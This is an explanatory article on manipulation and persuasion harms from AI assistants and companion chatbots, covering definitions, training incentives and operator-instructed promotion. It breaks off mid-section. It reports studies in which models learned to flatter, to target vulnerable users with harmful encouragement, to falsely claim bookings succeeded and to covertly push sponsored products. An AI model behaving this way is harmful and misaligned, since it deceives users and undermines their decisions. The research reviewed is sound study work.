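# Manipulative design and persuasion harms from AI systems: individual and institutional responses

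## What manipulation is and who takes part in an AI conversation

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Companion chatbots use the same technology to offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Both kinds of product can change what people believe, buy and do, and the companies that make them often profit from this. One view is that users should protect themselves by learning how the products work and using them sensibly. The opposing view is that this duty falls on the companies that design and deploy the products and the governments that regulate them. Both approaches require distinguishing manipulation from ordinary advice or salesmanship, and philosophers still disagree about how to do so.

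### Kinds of influence

Suppose a woman has $40 in her account, a $600 car repair to pay for, and rent due on Friday. She opens her lender's app and asks its assistant what to do. The lender sells a high-interest, short-term loan.

Persuasion is anything in an AI assistant's replies that aims to change what the user believes or does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use the word about this broadly in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, adding only that the person must be able, at least in theory, to resist.

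Rational persuasion works through relevant facts and sound reasons that she can examine and reject. The assistant might show her the full cost of the loan next to the cost of paying the garage in instalments, and recommend the cheaper option, even if that is the loan.

Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. For example, an AI assistant could first offer a borrower a $2,000 loan so that a $600 loan looks modest. This exploits anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later judgements towards it. The assistant could also wait to offer the loan until the borrower has written that she is afraid of eviction. It could do either without making a false statement.

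Deception plants a false belief, for example that an offer ends tonight when it does not. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, in which the deceived person reasons correctly but from a false premise. Accurate statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who talks about recent, real crashes to keep another person off a plane.

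Coercion leaves a person only one reasonable option. If a lender threatened to freeze a customer's account unless she borrowed, she would understand what was happening and give in anyway.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term "nudge" means a change to the setting of a choice that is meant to steer people without removing any options. For example, the app might preselect the shortest repayment period because it costs the least. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulative. Susser and colleagues think it depends on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits or corrects a weakness in people's decision-making. They don't consider a nutrition label manipulative. They are less comfortable with a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, though they allow that the benefit might justify it. The preselected repayment period looks more like the cafeteria than the label.

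Real conversations can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about her body. The lender's assistant could likewise include an accurate table of costs and a frightening sentence about eviction in the same reply.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues wrote their account with targeted advertising and social media in mind, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a firm accused of profiling voters and aiming advertisements at their "inner demons". They argue that manipulating people means influencing their decisions intentionally and covertly by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert when people are unaware of it and could not easily detect it if they tried. The vulnerabilities include biases that nearly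 everyone shares, such as anchoring, and a particular person's fears, debts or illnesses. One of the account's examples is a bank that aims advertisements for high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money.

They give three reasons why digital technology suits this kind of influence. Constant data collection exposes people's weak points. Apps can adapt to each person in real time. And people stop noticing a familiar tool, much as a driver stops noticing the windscreen. The woman in the example, for instance, is thinking about her rent and hardly about the app.

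However, hiddenness is an imperfect test for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and it points out that nagging and guilt trips are usually open. An assistant that brings up the loan in five replies in a row is not hiding its influence. Susser and colleagues would probably call this a failed attempt at manipulation, because a person who notices an influence can take it into account when deciding.

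Recognising an influence may not be enough to resist it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protective interfaces for chatbot users, cites research in which people recognised manipulative design and still reported that it had influenced them. Susser and colleagues themselves doubt that a bare notice would be enough, since the person would also need to know who is influencing her, how and why. It seems better to treat secrecy as a common and powerful feature of manipulation than as a requirement for it.

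### When nobody intends it

Carroll and colleagues examine four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to behave in a certain way when doing so raises the score it is trained to increase. Intent concerns whether the system is in some sense planning for a result. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Harm is the most political of the four, because measuring it requires deciding how a person would have fared without the system and which changes in that person count as bad.

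Intent is the hardest criterion to apply when a trained model does the influencing. Suppose the lender trains its assistant further, with completed loan applications as the only measure of success. Nobody instructs it to frighten customers, but during training, replies that mention eviction just before the offer lead to more applications, so the model learns to produce more such replies. An engineer who read the lender's instructions would find nothing wrong, yet the customer receives the same message at the same moment as if a cynical salesman had planned it.

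If manipulation requires a person who intends the hidden influence, this case falls outside the definition, which doesn't help the customer. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for intent in the system instead. In their account, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible. Such intent is hard to measure because several proposed tests depend on what the system expects its actions to cause, which researchers cannot directly observe in a language model.

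Dropping intent altogether also creates a problem. A model that generates replies more or less at random during training might produce one frightening line and never repeat it, and calling that manipulation seems too strict.

Philosophers have proposed several answers to this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. Some would say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense of the word. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator does not care whether the method of influence gives the person any real reason to act. Under a related proposal, the fault lies with a designer who took too little care to keep the system from manipulating people.

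El-Sayed and colleagues offer a more practical definition. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to persuade by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition does not require intent. It works well for the loan case because it separates manipulation from blame, which the older definitions combine. Whether the assistant manipulated the customer depends on its replies and their likely effect on her. What the lender meant or should have foreseen is a question of blame, which legal definitions treat in different ways.

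### Harm from the method and harm from the result

El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by influencing someone in a way that bypasses or exploits their reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the resulting belief or act.

Process harm and outcome harm can each occur alone. If the eviction message scares the customer into borrowing and she repays the loan without difficulty, she has suffered a process harm but perhaps no outcome harm. If an honest comparison leads her to borrow, and she then loses her job and defaults, the outcome is bad although nobody manipulated her. El-Sayed and colleagues give a similar example, in which sound arguments for a healthier diet lead to an eating disorder. They add that reasons the listener cannot understand do not count as rational persuasion, so overwhelming the customer with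 technical loan terms would be manipulation even if it looked like an argument.

AI companies' rules have mostly focused on outcomes, for example by addressing content that might encourage self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues want more attention to the process of persuasion, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories can help one user reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulated people are also more likely to make bad choices, so reducing manipulation should prevent some harmful outcomes.

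Susser and colleagues go further and regard lost money as secondary to the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity to decide for reasons she recognises as her own. They think that even manipulation for someone's own good harms her. The philosopher Sarah Buss disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, she argues that the target of manipulation still makes her own choice, and that much of ordinary life, including courtship, involves manipulation that people have no reason to reject. Her argument is fair when applied to courtship but much less persuasive when applied to a lender whose income depends on the choice it is steering.

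### From checkboxes to conversation

Designers had a name for manipulation built into software long before chatbots. Harry Brignull, a user-experience researcher and designer, coined "dark patterns" in 2010 for interfaces that trick people into doing things they would not otherwise do. That September, Engadget's *'Dark Patterns' gives name and definition to scammy web design practices* (2010) listed examples from his presentation, including shops that slip an extra item into the cart and services that are easy to join and nearly impossible to leave. The term has since entered the law, and the biography on Brignull's own site, Deceptive Patterns' *Dr Harry Brignull*, mentions the EU's Digital Services Act and the California Privacy Rights Act.

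Dark patterns work, and subtle ones have an advantage over aggressive ones. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which subtle dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people would sign up for a dubious service, while aggressive versions provoked a backlash.

A pre-ticked box is the same for every visitor, whereas a chatbot's manipulative patterns occur in the conversation, through tone, framing and social cues. Shi and colleagues define these patterns to include manipulative or deceptive strategies in dialogue, whether a designer planned them or they emerged from training. One common form is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

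According to *AI Watchdog*, a language model, by contrast, can generate manipulation in real time and personalise it. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long conversations let influence build up in steps too small to notice, and that no human reviews most of these conversations. Two customers could ask the lender's assistant the same question and get different pitches, each generated on the spot. An inspector who can document a checkbox with a photograph needs other methods to audit a conversation.

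Users do not reliably spot these patterns either. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral one. Participants readily objected to fake authority, invasions of privacy and obvious commercial bias, but they often accepted flattery and wordiness as normal chatbot behaviour. When asked who was responsible, some participants named the companies, some the model and some the users. The sample is too small to show how common each opinion is, but the disagreement is understandable because many parties can influence a chatbot's reply.

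### Developer, operator, advertiser and user

The developer trains the model, the operator deploys it in a product, and the user talks to it. In some products, an advertiser also pays to reach the user.

| Party | In the loan example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The AI company that trained the model | How it trained and tested the model | The model's general behaviour, and limits that nobody else can lift |
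| Operator | The lender | Its own instructions, the customer's account and any conversations it keeps | The instructions, the measure of success and the rest of the app |
| Advertiser | Another firm that pays for space in the app | Typically, how its advertisements perform | Its own advertisements |
| User | The customer | The conversation | Her messages, her settings and whether she stays |

Developers write this order into their rules. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models distinguishes between Anthropic, the operators who build on its technology, and the end users. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes a small set of hard rules that neither users nor businesses building on its models can override, and a larger set of defaults that leave them some control.

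Operators use that room mainly through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The lender might use its prompt to tell the model to bring up the loan whenever a customer is short of money. Lawfare notes that such prompts can change rapidly, and that Anthropic publishes its own while other AI labs keep theirs private. Anthropic's published prompts are for products that it operates itself, so the customer could not learn from them what her lender had written.

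Advertisers are the newest party. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* announced further pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. OpenAI states on a help page that the advertisements are labelled, run on systems separate from the chat model and may appear below a reply, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the reply. According to Search Engine Land, the context of a chat may still help to select the advertisements, although advertisers do not see the conversation. A woman who writes about her rent might therefore see an advertisement because of what she wrote. This is OpenAI's description of its own product, and other companies may set different limits. Shi and colleagues cite reports of conversational search services that test "sponsored follow-up questions" inside the chat.

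When so many parties are involved, it can be hard to identify a manipulator. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk compare the online world with *Othello*, where the audience knows that Iago is the manipulator. Online, they write, the question of who did it is harder to answer, "if that question makes sense at all". In the loan case, nobody wrote the line about eviction, but the lender could have chosen a different measure of success, and the developer could have trained the model not to exploit fear. The customer could only have read the reply more sceptically or closed the app.

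An individual-level response changes what users know or do. For example, *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that detects manipulation in a chat and helps the user resist it. An institutional response changes what companies may or must do, such as the limits Susser and colleagues want on the collection of personal data.

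## How training and engagement targets produce manipulative behaviour

The lender's assistant began mentioning eviction because replies that mentioned it brought in more loan applications. Most developers train on broader targets, such as whether people like a reply, and many companies also track how long people keep chatting. These targets are often harmless, but approval counts don't show whether people liked a reply because it was useful or because it flattered them, and chat length doesn't show whether people stayed because they were interested or because leaving felt awkward.

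### Turning approval into a reward

Once a language model can produce fluent text, developers train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these steps for ChatGPT and notes that the choice of scores, called reward signals, and the weight of each one shape how the finished model behaves. Training reinforces high-scoring replies regardless of why they scored well, so if flattery raises the score, the model will flatter more.

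The scores used in training traditionally come from a model of what paid raters prefer, an approach known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Users' reactions are an attractive substitute because they are free, arrive in huge numbers and come from the people the company wants as customers.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot as a training signal. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would earn one, and used that estimate as a reward alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. They chose hearts partly as a stand-in for retention, because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active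 in the second week.

They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The replies became noticeably more cheerful. In offline tests, helpfulness and safety scores fell with both weights, and helpfulness fell further with the larger one. The heart predictor also tended to give proper refusals lower scores, since people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. And because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat, too much weight on hearts led the model to sign off repeatedly with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Engineers call this reward hacking, which means that a measure rises without any improvement in what it was supposed to measure.

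A cheerful goodbye does little damage, but the same logic applies to agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the result, the direction of change depends on a covariance between endorsement and reward in the replies that the model would give before this training. To a first approximation, that comes down to comparing two averages:

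average reward of replies that endorse the user's view − average reward of replies that do not

Training makes endorsement more common if the difference is positive and rarer if it is negative, so even a slight preference for agreement is enough to make endorsement more common. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no company has, so it predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

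### How an average can favour exploiting a few

Suppose 1,000 people each tell an assistant that they plan to put their savings into a friend's business, and the company trains the assistant to earn as many thumbs-up ratings as possible. Of these people, 980 would prefer a frank opinion. The other 20 are lonely or desperate for encouragement, and they reward praise. The comparison below uses invented but plausible approval rates for three ways of answering.

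| Way of answering | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank with everyone | 686 (70%) | 8 (40%) | 694 |
| Flattering to everyone | 588 (60%) | 18 (90%) | 606 |
| Flattering only to the susceptible | 686 (70%) | 18 (90%) | 704 |

Flattering everyone scores worst because most people dislike it. Flattering only the 20 susceptible users scores best, so training pushes the model towards doing that. The reward doesn't account for the savings those users may lose. Anyone at the company who checks the average will see approval rise by one percentage point, which looks like a modest improvement to the product.

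If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it has to treat everyone alike, and with these numbers flattery raises its overall score only when more than a sixth of all users are susceptible. A model that can identify the susceptible users gains by flattering them however few there are, because it can stay frank with everyone else. People who write to a chatbot about their troubles give it plenty of clues about which group they belong to.

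*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows this pattern in simulation. The researchers began with a small Llama model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the Llama model on those ratings. The conversations included therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions.

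In the first set of experiments, harmful behaviour could earn high ratings from all the simulated users, and it appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy chats, the model began encouraging drug use, theft and violence when users wanted to hear it. In the booking task, the tool always failed but users could not see the error, and the model learned to tell them that their tickets were booked.

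The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, with background details suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users came across as independent. Even when 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect persisted when the background details did not directly describe anyone as gullible.

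Two remedies helped only in part. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. The model then scored better on standard safety tests, but its behaviour in the therapy chats barely improved. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about tickets and started talking people out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original.

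The experiments used only simulated users, some of whom the researchers designed to reward harmful replies. They therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common those users are. Williams and colleagues also concede that one of their set-ups, the advice about risky actions, was unrealistic. Still, they got similar results with models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, including one more than three times as large. It also seems very likely that at least one person in fifty rewards a chatbot at some point for saying something that is bad for them.

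### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of this problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

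In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, OpenAI had admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback".

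User approval also helped the update pass its final checks. OpenAI had run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, and most automated tests looked good too. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. A reward based on approval had probably pushed the model towards flattery, and a test based partly on approval was unlikely to reveal the problem.

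OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company called it an early assessment and did not report testing each change separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward. The episode still shows that a leading developer could miss a change in behaviour that was obvious within days of release.

### When people prefer the reply that serves them badly

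Approval can also mislead when the users are not especially vulnerable. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

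These rates date from 2025 and may not match what people see in the product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that results differ between a model's chat interface and its API, the connection programmers use. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the API, according to the 2025 preprint of their study.

The experiments on people are more informative about incentives. In one, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, and the other half to a version instructed to treat them as unjustified. Those who got the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted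 it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

Cheng and colleagues found larger effects on people's judgement in two further experiments, in which about 1,600 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Participants trusted the writer of the reply less when they were told it was an AI rather than a human, but the reply influenced them just as much.

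The study compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that condemned the user. The researchers left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the results do not show that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. The study also measured what participants said they would do, and few people enjoy being told that they behaved badly. But a company that trains on ratings collects them from people reacting in the same way, and participants in this study rated the agreeable replies higher.

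### Keeping people in the chat

Time spent differs from approval as a target because people can stay in a conversation they are not enjoying. Companies that make companion apps have a particular interest in time spent, since many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

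Researchers used GPT-4o to play the user in six popular apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at something the user would miss, and role-playing physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), produced no manipulative replies.

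De Freitas and colleagues tested these lines on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. All five tactics tested kept people longer than the plain farewell did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and anger led people to answer back after the others, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative farewell, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

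This is good evidence that the tactics exist and prolong conversations, but weaker evidence about where they come from. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the lines result from training, the companies' instructions or some side effect of tuning the models. Character.ai also lets users create its characters, so some of the clinginess may come from how users wrote them. The contrast with Flourish is consistent with commercial pressure being to blame, but one app is not enough to settle the question.

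### Competing for an audience

A company that avoids a manipulative tactic may lose customers to one that uses it. El and Zou simulated this competition in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. An audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between pairs of texts. El and Zou then trained each model on the texts that won. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict what the audience had thought of each text.

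The trained models won slightly more often, and in most cases they also misled more often. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou report that harmful content, including deceptive marketing, disinformation and populist rhetoric, rose in nine of ten comparisons between a model before and after training, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

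The headline figures make the effect sound larger than it was. The most striking, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, was an increase from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training. The simpler training raised Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches won barely more often than before.

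Human participants in El and Zou's experiment also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 paired comparisons. This confirms that the training made the descriptions more appealing, but not that misleading claims were the reason. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that training a model to win an audience can raise the rate of misleading claims without anyone asking for them, though the rate may stay low and sometimes falls.

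### Whether approval also tracks usefulness

Companies can reasonably reply that approval and retention, though imperfect, measure usefulness better than a developer's guess about what is good for people. On this view, people mostly approve of answers that help them and go back to tools that work. A chatbot that misled customers about bookings would soon lose them, and a company known for manipulating people would lose customers even faster.

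Some evidence suggests that people do not simply reward flattery. Han and colleagues found that replies likely to earn a heart generally scored well for helpfulness too, although they tended to score worse for safety. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined three large collections of human preferences between chatbot replies in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. People chose the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user had the facts right.

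An important exception to these averages arose when users made unsound claims about morals or relationships. In those cases, voters in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset built with people recruited in five countries to study differences in values, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena more closely resembles a thumbs-up button, because ordinary users vote there on their own conversations. The kind of feedback that is cheapest for companies may therefore be the most biased in the situations that Cheng and colleagues studied.

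Sycophancy also has sources other than approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. Training a small model with an automated judge whose grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness added only about 3 points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also change their answers to match sources other than the user, and that when the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models gave the source's answer more often. Some apparent flattery may therefore be a tendency to treat whatever is in the conversation as true. That could explain why a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, but it doesn't explain why Williams and colleagues' model encouraged only the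 users who would reward it.

The claim that distrust hurts companies holds up best for crude tactics. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. De Freitas and colleagues asked another 1,137 people to imagine using a companion app and rate, out of 100, how likely they were to abandon it after a particular farewell. The average was 46 after a plain goodbye, 70 when the chatbot begged the user to stay, and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. Companies that use those lines risk losing customers, and some have faced lawsuits over the design of their companions.

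After the "one more thing" line, however, the average was 43, statistically no different from the average after a plain goodbye. People rated that line as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, but they were no more inclined to leave the app or to warn others about it. That line had also kept people talking longest. Cheng and colleagues' participants even trusted the sycophantic chatbot more than the critical one, and some described the sycophantic one as objective or honest. Customers can punish a company only for manipulation that they notice and mind, so a company that relies on their complaints will tend to drop crude tactics and keep subtle ones.

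## How businesses and advertisers steer users through an assistant

A business can make an assistant manipulative even if nothing went wrong in the model's training. Suppose the lender drops its retrained assistant and licenses a well-behaved model that would normally compare the customer's options and recommend the cheapest. The lender still writes the system prompt, so it can give the model a goal that the customer never sees.

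### One sentence in the system prompt

A lender's system prompt could include a short instruction such as this invented one: "When a customer is short of money, present our QuickCash loan as the best fit and keep alternatives brief." Each time the customer sends a message, the lender's software gives the model the system prompt and the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply that fits both. A customer who asks about paying for a $600 car repair might then get a warm paragraph about the loan and half a line about paying the garage in instalments.

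Writing the sentence takes almost no effort, far less than retraining a model, and it takes effect with the next message. The lender can apply it to only some customers, change it for a new campaign or delete it before an inspection. The developer's earlier tests may not reveal the problem, because the same model gives balanced advice when a business asks for that.

It is also easier to say who is to blame in this case, because someone at the lender wrote down what the model should get customers to do and picked out the customers in trouble, whereas nobody intended the line about eviction that the lender's retrained assistant learned to produce. This case therefore fits even Susser and colleagues' demanding definition of manipulation, which requires intent.

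Many hidden instructions are harmless. A bookshop might tell its assistant to recommend only books in stock, and few customers would mind. An instruction becomes a problem when it makes the assistant slant its description of the options while the customer takes the reply for impartial advice.

### Why promotion inside advice is hard to spot

An advertisement on a search page has a visible border, so people can scroll past it, block it or learn to distrust it, although Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) note in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that many still fail to recognise one. In a chat, the same model chooses the options, describes them and answers the follow-up questions, so it can promote a product entirely through what it emphasises.

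The Center for Humane Technology (2025), a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, gives the example of a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview. The chatbot tells her to think first about her clothes. This might be unbiased advice, or she might be getting it because fashion retailers spend more on advertising than career counsellors do. She can't tell which from the reply alone, because she would need to compare it with the reply she would have got if no advertiser had paid.

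### The e-book experiment

Salvi and colleagues at Princeton measured the effect of such instructions in two experiments in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one book to receive after the study from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Their software randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, and a person choosing at random would pick one about 20% of the time.

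Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). Each of them saw one of the chatbot's four versions.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
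| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score measures what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

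Moving from a search page to a chat made a difference of only 4.4 percentage points by itself, which was not statistically significant. Instructing the models to persuade added another 34 points. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models. Without the instruction, the models also described sponsored and other books in nearly identical language. This is good evidence that the slant came from the instructions rather than an existing bias in the models.

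The persuasive chatbots praised the sponsored books lavishly and linked them to the reader's tastes. They attached caveats to other books far more often, described them flatly and wrote an average of 67 fewer words about each one. They rarely made outright false claims in favour of sponsored books.

Underselling the alternatives may have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations where the model hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each person, and some readers may have been easier to persuade from the start. But if underselling does affect choices, a customer could miss a good option without reading anything that sounds like a sales pitch.

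### Labels and concealment

In the labelled version, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and a "Sponsored" label appeared beside those books throughout. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2%. The drop was not statistically significant, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

Labels may still help despite that result. Salvi and colleagues had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points, so they could easily have missed a benefit half that size. They also tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on a new group of people. The safest reading is that the label and warning left most of the effect in place. The label also didn't change the models' sales talk, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

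The low detection score in the labelled group is surprising because the labels showed the answer on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the chatbot's arguments. For example, a person could know that a book is sponsored and still take "this one suits you perfectly" as the chatbot's honest opinion.

When the models were told to hide their persuasion, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly and without labels. But concealment also eliminated more than half of the increase in sponsored choices that open persuasion had produced over the search page. A business worried about complaints might accept that tradeoff. The few participants who reported bias in the concealed version mostly named books that were sponsored, so the main difficulty was noticing the promotion at all.

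### Whether the readers were harmed

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or swap it for a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, depending on the version, and none of the differences were significant. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, which is roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. In the search-page version, it fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant.

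Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, not just superficial compliance. This seems slightly overstated. The persuaded readers valued their books about as much as everyone else did, but nobody seems to have valued them highly. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and most people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar. The test could easily have missed a modest drop in how much the persuaded readers valued their books.

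The outcome harm was probably small, because participants spent none of their own money and a randomly sponsored novel is about as likely to please as any other. The process harm is clearer. The models talked down books only because they had no sponsor, and most participants didn't notice. With real products, sellers of the unsponsored ones would also lose customers for reasons unrelated to quality.

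In real markets, companies pay to promote the products they most want to sell rather than a random selection, and these may be products that customers would otherwise reject. Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to larger purchases such as electronics or financial products. People may be more careful with a loan than with a free book, but a mistake would also cost them far more.

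### Advisers that push a bad choice

An earlier experiment tested advisers that pushed people towards options worse for them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems to solve with the help of GPT-4o. Some problems involved purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others involved emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend.

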